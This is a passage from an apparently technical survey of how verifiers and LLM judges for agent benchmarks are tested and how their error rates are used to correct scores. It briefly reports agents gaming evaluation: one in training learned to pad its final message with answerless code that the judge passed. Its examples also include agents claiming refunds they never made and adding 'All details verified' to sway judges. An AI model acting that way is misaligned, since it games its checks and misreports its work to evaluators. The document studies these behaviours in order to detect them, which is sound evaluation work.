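Answers that differ but are equally good make a harder test. Usami and colleagues built 60 pairs in which both answers met the same requirements on a checklist, and showed each pair to three judges in both orders:

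| Judge | Same answer won twice | Same position won twice | One win, one tie | Tied twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

The first two judges both stated a preference in at least 99% of calls, but for different reasons. Llama chose by position almost every time. An evaluator can correct for that by running both orders and treating contradictory choices as a tie. Qwen2.5-14B preferred the same answer in both orders on 27 pairs, and swapping the order won't remove that preference. The preference may not be an error, because two answers can satisfy the same checklist while one is better written. For this reason, Usami and colleagues based their main test on exact duplicates. They also excluded 51 pairs of supposedly equivalent answers from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges, because nobody had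 independently confirmed that the answers meant the same.

A judge that always declares a tie would pass every null test, so the evaluator also needs pairs with a clear winner. For 102 items from RewardBench 2, Usami and colleagues paired the better answer once with itself and once with a worse answer of similar length. They used two prompts, a neutral one and one with stricter criteria:

| Judge | Prompt | Preferences between identical answers | Picked the better answer |
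|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 59% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 87% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 79% |

All four combinations passed the null test perfectly and differ only in the second column. In the earlier experiment, the strict prompt eliminated Qwen2.5-32B's false preferences between equally good answers, but it also reduced how often the judge detected a small difference in quality, from 94% to 50%, with the missed cases scored as ties. An evaluator who tuned the prompt on null tests alone would have chosen the strict one.

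Averages over different kinds of question can mislead in the same way as the pooled blank inputs. In a further test on 485 items, another judge passed both tests overall. With the strict prompt, however, it picked the better answer on only 58 (38%) of the 154 items about following precise instructions. Judges in agent benchmarks often have to decide whether an agent followed precise instructions.

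### Placebo labels

A judge may also react to information that has nothing to do with the quality of the answer, such as the name of the model that wrote it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this by changing the labels on pairs of summaries while leaving the summaries alone. In each pair, a language model had written one summary and an older program had assembled the other from sentences in the source. The judge compared them under five conditions:

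- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** each summary carries the correct label.
- **Flip:** the labels are swapped.
- **Placebo:** the summaries carry badges that look credible but convey nothing.
- **Reveal after:** the judge first sees the swapped labels and then the correct ones.

The blind condition is the baseline, and any systematic difference from it is an effect of the labels. The placebo is the cleanest control because its badge is meaningless, so a judge has no good reason to change its scores in response. A correct label can be real evidence if one kind of system usually writes better summaries, so it may be reasonable for a judge to take it into account.

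Tapwal and colleagues report that labels and placebos substantially affected the judges. They examined the written explanations as well as the choices, because a judge can keep its verdict but change its reasons to suit the label. This matters to anyone who uses the explanations to decide whether to trust a verdict. In the remedy that worked best in their tests, the judge first writes notes on each summary, with quotations from the source. Once the notes are locked, the judge scores the summaries from them and ranks the summaries.

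For the refund task, a placebo test would add the line "Response checked by quality team" to the message that reports $88. The judge should still fail it. Agents can also produce such labels themselves, for example by ending a message with "All details verified". An evaluator can add that sentence to any wrong candidate to see whether it improves the verdict.

### The MCP-Atlas judge

The most direct audit of a judge in an agent benchmark concerns *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,000 tasks in which an agent has to find information with real online tools and report it. Each task lists the factual claims that a correct answer should contain, 4.7 on average. A model judge gives each claim 1 point if the answer fulfils it, half a point if it partly does and 0 otherwise. The answer passes if its average score is at least 0.75.

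Zhang and colleagues tested the judge on 500 tasks with constructed answers. The judge's prompt allows numbers to be off by up to 5%, so they included numbers just inside and just outside that limit. For a claim about an $80 refund, these would be $83.20 and $84.80.

| Answer given to the judge | Correct behaviour | Tasks with an error |
|---|---|---|
| The reference claims, word for word | Mark every claim as fulfilled | 25 |
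| The same input twice | Give the same verdict | 72 |
| A correct paraphrase of the reference | Pass | 47 |
| Numbers off by 4% | Pass | 100 |
| Numbers off by 6% | Fail | 40 |

The judge changed its verdict on 14% of the tasks when nothing in the input had changed. It was run at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next word and should in principle repeat itself. The same instability, rather than the wording, could explain some of the 47 rejected paraphrases, since the judge also withheld full credit on 25 tasks when it received the claims verbatim. Zhang and colleagues don't name the judge model. They also don't say who confirmed that the paraphrases were correct, so a few of the 47 may be incorrect.

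In the tests on numbers, the judge applied its stated limit only loosely, and it was more often too strict than too lenient. Its error rates can't be calculated because Zhang and colleagues don't report how many tasks had a number to change. If every task had one, the judge would have wrongly rejected 20% of the values inside the limit and wrongly accepted 8% of those outside it. If only half did, both rates would double.

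A judge whose verdicts on single tasks are unstable can still produce overall scores that look steady, because changes in opposite directions cancel. If each of the 72 changes were equally likely to go in either direction, the total would typically shift by 8 or 9 tasks out of 500, which is less than two percentage points. Anyone who uses individual verdicts, to study why agents fail or to train one, is still affected by the full 14% rate of changed verdicts. That rate could be higher or lower on real answers, since it probably depends on how many of them are close to the 0.75 threshold.

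Bandi and colleagues instead compared three judges (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4), each of which scored all the answers of 20 agents. Each agent's score varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points depending on the judge, and Claude Opus 4.7 came second, third or fifth. Bandi and colleagues advise against reading much into small gaps near the top, where the leader is 3.1 points ahead of the runner-up. But this comparison can't show how often the judges are wrong, because all three work from the same claims and could make the same mistakes, and nobody knew in advance which answers were correct. Evaluators need that knowledge to correct a score for the judge's errors, and constructed answers provide it.

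### Giving the judge less to decide

There is no good reason to have a language model decide whether $83.20 is within 5% of $80. A program can do it without error. Meta Superintelligence Labs (2025), in *ARE*, describe a verifier built on this principle for Gaia2, a benchmark in which agents use the apps on a simulated phone. People wrote a reference list of actions for each task, including only those that change something, such as sending an email. The verifier then works through these steps:

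1. It counts how often the agent used each tool that changes something. If the counts differ from the reference, the run fails.
2. It tries to match every reference action to one of the agent's actions. Program code compares the details that have to be exact, such as which email the agent replied to.
3. A model judge compares only the free text, such as the body of the email, with the reference text and the task in view.
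4. Code checks that the agent did things in an acceptable order and, where it matters, at the right time.

In the refund task, code would compare the order number, the amount and the card, and the model would see only the message.

Meta's team first tested this verifier with perturbed reference actions. They knew whether each change kept the reference correct or made it wrong, and checked that the verifier's verdict matched. These tests are quick to rerun whenever the verifier changes, but as the team points out, they cover only behaviour that someone anticipated, and real agents may never produce such runs.

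The verifier was also compared with a judge-only baseline on 450 hand-labelled agent runs from Gaia2. The baseline used the same model as the verifier, Llama 3.3 70B, and received the agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt.

| Verifier | Agreed with the human label | Passed runs that were correct | Correct runs that it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
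| Code and model judge (ARE) | 98% | 99% | 95% |

These figures imply that about 140 of the 450 runs were correct. The judge alone would have passed roughly a third of the 310 wrong runs, while the combined verifier passed only one or two. The combined verifier also had a lower false-reject rate, 5% compared with 17%. Both used the same model, so the difference comes from how much the model had to decide and how the verifier presented the decision.

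The comparison favours the combined verifier in some ways. Meta's team had tuned the verifier's prompts for Llama, and when Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 replaced Llama, the share of correct runs that the verifier passed fell to 89%. The human labels also record the verdict the verifier was expected to return. Under the verifier's rules, an agent that sends a message through the Messages app fails if the reference used the Chats app. The team tried to write tasks with only one correct set of actions, but if a task has a second, a label that follows the rules would count the verifier's rejection of it as correct.

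When Meta's team used an early version of the verifier to train an agent, the model judge was still the weak point. On search tasks, where the only action that counts is the final message to the user, the agent learned to fill that message with increasingly complex code that contained no answer, and the judge passed it. The team fixed this by also asking the judge whether the message was sensible.

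## From control results to error rates and corrected scores

Suppose a verifier passes 10% of the wrong candidates in a control suite and fails 5% of the correct ones, and an agent then scores 40% with that verifier. If the verifier errs on the agent's attempts as often as it did on the controls, the agent actually succeeded about 35% of the time. This corrected score is uncertain because the error rates are themselves estimates, often from a few dozen controls.

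### The formula

Let *a* be the verifier's false-accept rate and *b* its false-reject rate. Let *t* be the agent's true success rate (the share of its attempts that are correct) and *p* its observed success rate (the share that the verifier passes).

The verifier passes a share 1 − *b* of the correct attempts, which make up *t* of the total, and a share *a* of the wrong attempts, which make up the remaining 1 − *t*. So

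*p* = (1 − *b*)*t* + *a*(1 − *t*)

and solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*p* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen's 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Medical researchers describe such a test by its sensitivity, the share of ill people it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. If a pass counts as a positive result, a verifier's sensitivity is 1 − *b* and its specificity is 1 − *a*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to model judges in this way. Some papers instead count a defect as the positive result, which swaps the two terms. In those papers, a judge with a sensitivity of 20% has a false-accept rate of 80%.

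With *a* = 0.10, *b* = 0.05 and *p* = 0.40, the estimate is 0.30/0.85 = 0.353. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 353 were correct, and the verifier passed 335 of them. It also passed 65 of the 647 wrong ones, for a total of 400 passes.

The same verifier can be nearly harmless on one benchmark and ruinous on another, depending on how often agents succeed:

| True success rate | Observed success rate | Share of passes that are wrong |
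|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 100% |
| 5% | 14.25% | 67% |
| 35.3% | 40% | 16% |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 5% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 1% |

On a benchmark where the agent solves 5% of the tasks, the score is nearly three times the true solve rate, and two thirds of the passes are false. Someone who reads the passing transcripts to learn how the agent solved the hard tasks will mostly be reading failures. As the agent improves, it produces fewer wrong attempts for the verifier to pass and more correct ones for it to fail. The two errors cancel when *t* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is two thirds here. Above that, the score is too low.

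The formula can also give impossible answers. With this verifier, an observed rate of 8% gives an estimate of −2.4%, which Lee and colleagues would report as zero. Chance can produce a small shortfall like this one. A large shortfall means that the verifier accepts a smaller share of the agent's wrong attempts than of the controls, and the evaluator needs different controls.

### What 72 failed no-op runs establish

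A verifier can have a false-accept rate above zero even if it accepts none of the wrong candidates in a control suite. If the rate is *a*, the chance that the verifier rejects all *n* independent wrong candidates is (1 − *a*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *a* is about 3/*n*. An evaluator who sees no false accepts in *n* controls can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Lowering that bound to 5% takes about 60 controls, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

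In the audit of official verifiers for *Veritas*, the tests for 72 terminal tasks rejected every no-op run. That bounds the rate of accepting a no-op at 3/72, or about 4%, for tasks like these. But all 72 runs used the same candidate, so running it on another thousand tasks would tighten the bound without testing a second kind of mistake. When the auditors damaged the reference solutions of tasks from the same two benchmarks, the tests accepted 15 of the 204 candidates that were really wrong, or 7%.

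A pooled rate would hide how often the verifier accepts damaged solutions, because no-ops are easy to reject. It is better to estimate a rate for each kind of wrong candidate and weight the rates by how often the agent fails in each way. For example, if a fifth of an agent's failed attempts stop early with nothing done and the rest are near-misses, and the verifier accepts none of the former and 10% of the latter, then *a* is about 8%. The weights have to come from reading real failures, and even then, constructed near-misses may not resemble real ones.

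Even a false-accept rate of 4% matters when tasks are hard. If the agent's true success rate is 5% and the verifier never rejects a correct attempt, the score rises to 8.8%, and 43% of the passes are wrong.

### Many controls from few tasks

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the controls are independent, but controls for the same task rarely are. They all go through the same tests, so one fault can produce several false accepts. For example, a verifier that doesn't check the refund's destination will wrongly accept refunds to card 7731, to store credit and to a stranger's account.

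Suppose an evaluator makes 30 corruptions for each of 10 tasks and the verifiers reject all 300. If the 300 controls were independent, the upper bound on the rate of missed corruptions would be 1%. At the other extreme, each task's verifier catches either all of its corruptions or none, so the evaluator has only 10 independent observations and the bound is 26%. Survey statisticians handle the cases in between by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of controls per task and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same task. With *m* = 30 and ρ = 0.2, the 300 controls count as about 44 independent ones, and the bound is 7%.

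Verifier errors cluster strongly. In VerifierBench, for example, verifiers that rejected everything produced most of the false rejects recorded in detail. For the same amount of work, a few controls on each of many tasks therefore usually give a better estimate of the error rate than many controls on a few tasks. A long list of corruptions for one task is still useful for finding faults in that task's verifier.

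When some controls get wrong verdicts, the evaluator can measure the uncertainty in the error rate with a bootstrap. A program draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the controls of each drawn task together, and recalculates the error rate. It repeats this a few thousand times to see how much the rate varies. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) resampled this way because its 300 cases came from only 112 questions. The bootstrap doesn't help when a suite has no false accepts, since every resample will show a rate of zero. In that case, the cautious choice is to use the number of tasks, rather than the number of controls, as *n* in 3/*n*.

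### How uncertain a corrected score is

A corrected score inherits uncertainty from the agent's attempts and from both kinds of control. With *N* attempts, *n*₀ negative controls and *n*₁ positive controls, all independent, Lee and colleagues give its variance as approximately

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + (1 − *t*)² *a*(1 − *a*)/*n*₀ + *t*² *b*(1 − *b*)/*n*₁ ] / (1 − *a* − *b*)².

If the agent that scored 40% made 500 attempts, and the error rates came from 100 negative and 100 positive controls, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.00048, 0.00038 and 0.00006. The corrected score is 35.3%, with a 95% interval of 7 points either way, from 28% to 42%. That interval contains the uncorrected 40%, so with this many controls the evaluator can't be sure that the uncorrected score was too high. More attempts would narrow the interval, but even with unlimited attempts it would be 4.8 points either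 way, because the uncertainty from the controls would remain.

The uncorrected score has a narrower interval, at 4.3 points either way, but that interval describes the verifier's pass rate rather than the true success rate. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, using 1,000 attempts and 200 labelled answers. Over 10,000 repetitions, their interval contained the true success rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. The ordinary interval around the uncorrected score almost never did, except near the rate where the two errors cancel.

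An evaluator who constructs controls, instead of labeling real answers, can also choose the ratio of negative to positive ones. Lee and colleagues show that when both error rates are small, the interval is shortest with about (1/*p* − 1)√(*a*/*b*) negative controls for each positive one. In the example this ratio is 2.1, so using 136 negative and 64 positive controls instead of 100 of each would reduce the uncertainty slightly, from 4.8 points to 4.4. On the benchmark where the observed rate is 14.25%, the best ratio is 8.5 to 1, because nearly all the attempts are wrong and the false-accept rate therefore matters most.

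If people have to do the labelling anyway, they could label some of the agent's attempts and report the share that are correct. Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting a judge's scores does better than that for the same number of labels. If *a* and *b* are equal, it does better only when both are below about 15%, even with unlimited judged attempts and a success rate of 50%, where the judge helps most. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

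### When the correction breaks down

The denominator 1 − *a* − *b*, known as Youden's *J*, is the verifier's pass rate on correct candidates minus its pass rate on wrong ones. When *J* is zero, the verifier passes both equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about correctness and can't be used to correct the score. When *J* is just above zero, the correction greatly magnifies any error in its inputs.

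Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) give a severe example of this problem in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They used two model judges to estimate how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, with human labels for a tenth of the 400 to 500 votes in each comparison. In the samples they report, *J* was between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals for the corrected estimates were on average between 76 and 96 points wide on a 100-point scale, so the estimates gave almost no information about which model people preferred.

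The best alternatives had intervals of 27 to 30 points. One of them, a version of prediction-powered inference, starts from a random sample of the agent's attempts that people have labelled. It takes the share of correct attempts in the sample and adjusts it according to whether the verifier passed a larger share of attempts outside the sample than inside it. If the verifier is poor, the method gives the adjustment little weight and relies mainly on the labels. The sample has to contain the agent's real attempts in their natural proportions. A control suite can't replace it, because the evaluator decided how many of the controls would be correct. That decision doesn't affect the Rogan–Gladen formula, because *a* and *b* are each measured within one kind of candidate.

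The formula assumes that *a* and *b* are the same for the controls and the attempts. If the evaluator had measured *a* only with no-op runs and found zero, the formula would have raised the score from 40% to 42%, further from the true score of 35%.

In Crayton's data, the measured error rate depended heavily on the choice of cases. He checked an automatic scorer that looks for unsupported factual claims in models' answers, using a second language model's labels as the reference. The scorer missed 34% of the unsupported claims in a sample he had deliberately filled with difficult answers, compared with 3% in a sample balanced across models and prompts. The difficult sample was useful for finding faults, but using its error rates to correct the scores of ordinary answers would have been a serious mistake.

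All of these problems occur together in a system that Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe. It is a deployed agent that takes orders for a coffee brand, with a built-in model judge and an automatic gate that passes or fails each conversation. A human reviewer found 9 recurring problems in one batch of test conversations, of which the gate had caught 2. Pooled over several batches, it caught about 18%, which makes the false-accept rate roughly 0.8. Nobody had measured the false-reject rate. If such a gate passed 90% of conversations, the corrected success rate would depend almost entirely on that missing number:

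| Assumed false-reject rate | Corrected success rate | Defective conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 67% | 33% |
| 10% | 100% | 0% |

Zhang, Wang and Lei present their own version of this calculation only as an illustration, partly because the 18% is a share of recurring problems, while the formula takes a share of conversations.

In another batch, the gate passed all 100 conversations, but the reviewer confirmed 23 defects in them. By the 3/*n* rule, the gate's detection rate for such defects could be anything up to 13%. The observed rates are *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *p* = 1, which reduce the formula to 0/0, so it cannot give a corrected score when the gate passes everything.

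This happened mostly because the gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate passed them all. Testing the system on one conversation with an obvious error in the order would have revealed this at once. The right response to such a result is to repair the verifier, and a correction formula is at best a temporary fix.

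### Comparing two agents

Many readers of a leaderboard care less about the scores than about which agent is better. If the verifier has the same error rates for both agents, the formula for *p* gives

*p*₁ − *p*₂ = (1 − *a* − *b*)(*t*₁ − *t*₂).

The gap shrinks but keeps its direction, as long as the verifier is better than chance. With *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.05, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.5. With *a* = 0.40 and *b* = 0.10, it appears as 5, and the evaluator needs about four times as many attempts to distinguish it from chance. This may partly explain why repairing Terminal-Bench changed the scores more than the ranking.

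Equal error rates are a strong assumption because agents can word their answers differently. Suppose agent A gets 50% of its refund tasks right and agent B gets 45% right, and the verifier accepts 10% of the wrong attempts of both. A often writes "80 dollars", which the search for "$80" misses, so the verifier rejects 20% of A's correct attempts and only 2% of B's. A then scores 45.0% and B scores 49.6%, even though A gets more tasks right.

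Crayton calculates this distortion exactly. The verifier changes an agent's score by *a*(1 − *t*) − *b* × *t*, and the error in the observed gap is the difference between these changes for the two agents. The change is −5.0 points for A and +4.6 for B, which turns A's 5-point lead into a 4.6-point deficit.

Correcting both scores with one shared pair of error rates doesn't help. Using the average false-reject rate of 11% for A and B would widen the false gap from 4.6 to 5.8 points, because the correction divides the gap by 0.79. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a much worse real case. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and Mistral Large judged whether each model's reasoning led to the correct answer. It rejected 25% of Gemma's correct responses and 1% of Qwen's.

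| Method | Gemma | Qwen | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected, Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected, each model's own error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered inference | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

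The raw verdicts rank the wrong model higher. The shared correction divides this false gap by Qwen's *J* of 0.38, which nearly triples it and gives an interval far from the true gap. Using separate error rates for each model removes the false confidence, but Gemma's *J* is only 0.09, so the result is useless. Prediction-powered inference gets the direction of the gap right but exaggerates its size.

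Fiedler chose biology as an example of failure, and in his more favorable example, mathematics, the judges' error rates differed much less between the models. The judge also had the unusual task of grading reasoning with the final answer letter removed. It may have rejected some responses that reached the right letter through bad reasoning, and the comparison with the answer key counts those rejections as errors. The case still shows that an evaluator who measured the judge on one model's answers could publish a confident but wrong comparison. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and treating any clear difference as a warning, but notes that a small difference is no guarantee.

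High overall accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a scorer's error rates are similar across the agents being compared. Crayton compared prompts rather than agents, but the same arithmetic applies. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then received a follow-up message that either neutrally asked them to reconsider or pressured them. The scorer agreed with the reference labels on 92% of the balanced sample, but the share of harmless answers it wrongly flagged ranged from 3% under one prompt to 33% under another. With only 48 answers per prompt, this spread could be partly chance, and a test for any difference between the prompts was inconclusive.

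So Crayton compared the prompts directly by having the reference model label the same 300 cases under each one. A message expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims over the neutral message by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by 2.3 points (interval −3.2 to +7.8) according to the reference labels. The scorer had overestimated the effect by 7 points (1.3 to 12.8). Two other comparisons kept their direction, and none reversed. The reference is also a language model, so these figures measure disagreement between two automatic systems, although a third model gave similar results.

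He also tried the Rogan–Gladen correction on one of the comparisons that held up, using separate error rates for each prompt. The gap was 11.3 points under the scorer and 7.0 under the reference. The corrected gap was 3.2 points, but its interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7 because 48 labelled answers per prompt were far too few for a precise correction.

An evaluator comparing two agents can do the equivalent of Crayton's direct check by adjudicating both agents' attempts at a random set of tasks. If the gap between the agents' scores on those tasks is about the same with the adjudicated verdicts as with the verifier's, the evaluator has some reason to believe the gap is real. Constructed controls can help earlier if the evaluator writes equivalent variants in each agent's style and checks that the verifier accepts them equally often.

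### Repeating the verifier

Evaluators who use a model judge often run it several times on each attempt and take the majority verdict. If the errors are independent, a judge that is wrong 35% of the time on every candidate will be wrong only about 24% of the time after a majority vote of five, but a judge that is wrong 65% of the time will be wrong about 76% of the time.

The errors of repeated runs are rarely independent, because the judge sees the same candidate each time and may misread it in the same way. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VSTRESS*, simulated this. They took 512 items with known yes-or-no labels and generated five verdicts for each, with every verdict wrong about 35% of the time. Then they made the errors increasingly shared: for a growing proportion of items, the other four verdicts simply copied the first. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two kinds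 of item, changed like this:

| Items with copied verdicts | One verdict | Majority of five | Items where at least four agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 75% | 47% |
| 25% | 64% | 73% | 60% |
| 50% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 75% | 64% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% | 64% | 64% | 100% |

The benefit of voting shrinks steadily to zero, while the verdicts agree more and more often. An evaluator who took agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore trust the judge most when the extra runs added nothing. The copying is artificial, and real judges will share their errors in less regular ways.

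Repeated runs of a judge usually share some but not all of their errors. Suppose that out of every 10 wrong candidates, the judge has a 10% chance of passing each of 8 and a 90% chance of passing each of the other 2, perhaps because those 2 end with a confident summary. Its false-accept rate is 26%. A majority vote of five runs almost always rejects the 8 and almost always passes the 2, so the rate falls to 21%, and no number of further runs will bring it below 20%. Voting makes the judge more consistent, which is useful for a judge like the one in MCP-Atlas that changed its verdict on 14% of identical inputs, but it can't correct errors that the judge makes on most runs.

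An ordinary program gives the same verdict every time, so running it again adds no information. For the same reason, five verdicts on one control count as one observation in the 3/*n* bound. If the published score uses majority verdicts, the evaluator has to measure *a* and *b* with majority verdicts too, because a majority vote has different error rates from a single run.

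## How far constructed errors stand in for real ones

Every corruption test assumes that a verifier which catches constructed errors will also catch the errors agents make. Correcting a score requires a stronger assumption, that the verifier catches both kinds at the same rate. Software engineers have tested the weaker assumption on human programmers' bugs, and it mostly holds, with some clear exceptions. There is less evidence about agents, but it suggests the two rates can differ a lot in either direction.

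### Competent programmers and the coupling effect

Budd and colleagues base their argument for mutation testing on the competent-programmer hypothesis, which is that a program *P* is either correct or close to a correct program. If *P* passes every test, and every program close to *P* that behaves differently from it gives a different result on at least one test, then *P* must be correct. This is because a correct program close to *P* would match it on every test and so must behave like *P* everywhere.

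Φ is usually far too large to check, so mutation testing assumes that tests that distinguish *P* from its mutants, a small part of Φ, will also distinguish it from the rest. This is called the coupling effect. Budd and colleagues treated both ideas as open questions. They proved a form of the coupling effect for decision tables, which are lists of rules that match conditions to actions, provided no two rules lead to the same actions. Without that restriction, it can fail. In their counterexample, eight test inputs distinguish a small table from all its mutants but not from another table that behaves differently.

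For agents, the competent-programmer hypothesis would mean that a wrong attempt is close to a correct one. This is true of an agent that refunds $88 instead of $80, but not of one that misreads the request and sends the customer a new kettle, or one that makes no refund and claims it did. The evaluator creates errors by damaging a correct solution, whereas the agent starts from the task statement and may never get near a correct solution. A thorough verifier may still catch attempts that are far from correct, but the classical argument gives no reason to expect it.

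### Mutants and real software bugs

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, tested the coupling effect on 357 bugs that developers had found and fixed in five open-source Java programs. They generated about 230,000 mutants from the fixed versions. For each bug, they compared two sets of the developers' tests that were identical except for one test that detected the bug. If adding that test also killed at least one more mutant, they counted the bug as coupled to a mutant. An engineer trying to kill that mutant might well have written a test that found the bug.

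| Is the bug coupled to a mutant? | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 262 | 73% |
| No, but a stronger or new mutation operator could help | 32 | 9% |
| No, and no suitable operator exists | 63 | 18% |

Most of the 63 bugs in the last row came from a wrong algorithm, which the developers had to modify or rewrite. Another seven were code that shouldn't have been there. Small damage to a correct program rarely produces one built on the wrong idea. The same is probably true of agents' work. No small change to the refund reference produces what an agent would submit if it had misunderstood the shop's refund policy.

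Even coupled bugs were coupled to few mutants. When the extra test ran no new lines of code, it killed an average of two more mutants. With roughly 640 mutants per bug, detecting a real bug could raise the mutation score by as little as 0.3 percentage points. An evaluator who sees a 97% detection rate shouldn't dismiss the other 3%, because one surviving corruption may represent a mistake that agents make often.

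Just and colleagues also used software to generate about 35,000 test suites and compared those that detected a given bug with those that didn't. For 182 of the 194 bugs they could study this way, the suites that detected the bug had significantly higher mutation scores, after allowing for differences in how much code the suites ran. This supports using mutants to decide which of two verifiers is better, but a verifier that catches 90% of mutants may catch a very different share of agents' mistakes.

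The result also depends on how closely a mutant has to match a bug. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* grades each match by how many tests fail and why. By that standard, only 10% of 32,002 mutants were strongly coupled to a real bug, and about half of the 144 bugs had at least one strongly coupled mutant.

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) found that mutants resembled real bugs, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. If this also holds for agent evaluation, a suite of carefully written near-misses will make a verifier look worse than it is. But the finding is old and rests on little data. Just and colleagues point out that only one of the eight programs in that study contained real bugs, and that a later replication on the same program, with a different mutation tool, found only a weak correlation between catching mutants and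 catching bugs.

A developer had noticed each of the 357 bugs that Just and colleagues studied, and an automated test could reproduce each one. Bugs that nobody noticed might be less like mutants, and those matter most for a verifier.

### Wrong patches that real agents submitted

On SWE-bench Verified, constructed errors and real ones give very different evidence about the quality of the tests. When Zhang and colleagues removed one line from the reference patches, the tests rejected the damaged patch on every task with stable verdicts. That result alone would suggest that the tests were nearly perfect.

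In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined patches that real agents had submitted. They used a language model to write additional tests and found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose original tests were insufficient. A random sample of 140 tasks, the number Zhang and colleagues used, would contain about seven of these. The 93 engineers who screened the benchmark for OpenAI had also missed the 26 tasks.

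Across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the same benchmark, Yu and colleagues found 36 such tasks and 345 wrong patches that the original tests had passed. That is almost ten patches per task, because many agents attempt the same tasks and a gap in the tests can let several wrong patches through. The corrections affected 24.4% of leaderboard entries on Verified and changed 11 rankings. On Lite, they affected 40.9% of entries and changed 18 rankings. A test written by a language model can be too strict, so some of the 345 patches may be acceptable, but the original tests clearly had gaps that dropping a line didn't reveal.

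*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes an agent's wrong patch that passed the tests. The mathematics library SymPy sometimes rejected valid coordinates with the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted," and the patch stopped this. But SymPy should still raise the error when a coordinate is imaginary, and in the paper's test case it does so only with the reference patch.

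The agent fixed the reported bug but also removed a safeguard. Dropping a line from the reference wouldn't produce this mistake. A damaged reference usually leaves the reported bug partly unfixed, and the benchmark's tests are best at detecting that. SWE-bench is poorly suited to catching side effects like this because, as Wang and colleagues explain, it runs only the test files that the original developers changed along with their fix. A patch can break something that another test file covers and still pass. A better corruption for these tasks would keep the whole fix and break something nearby.

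### Mutants and submissions on the same benchmark

In *GameEngineBench*, La, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested their verifiers on both mutants and real submissions. In each of their 110 tasks, an agent must write a missing feature for a game built with Unreal Engine. Hidden tests check the result at three main levels. Unit tests run single functions, integration tests place objects in an artificial game world, and end-to-end tests play a full session, often with several players connected over a network. Some errors appear only in a full session, such as when the server calculates a player's health correctly but never sends the new value to the other players.

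La and colleagues made 567 single-fault mutants of the reference solutions for 72 tasks. Language models helped draft the mutants, and the team reviewed them to remove invalid and harmless ones. The full tests rejected 550, or 97%. The team calls this rate an upper bound because it had used the same mutants to find and repair weak tests.

Suppose the evaluator in the refund task finds that the message check accepts "$800" and repairs it by requiring that no digit follows "$80". The check now rejects "$800", and the detection rate goes up. But the check still accepts a message that promises "$80.50", because the character after "$80" is a decimal point. The repair fixed only part of the fault, and rerunning the same control can't reveal the rest.

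For the comparison with real errors, the team graded 1,210 submissions from eleven combinations of model, settings and agent program. The full tests rejected 926 of them. The table shows how many rejections depended on the more realistic tests:

| | Mutants | Agents' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by the full tests | 550 | 926 |
| Rejected only by end-to-end tests | 193 (35%) | 209 (23%) |
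| Rejected only by checks on another player's copy of the game | 87 (16%) | 64 (7%) |

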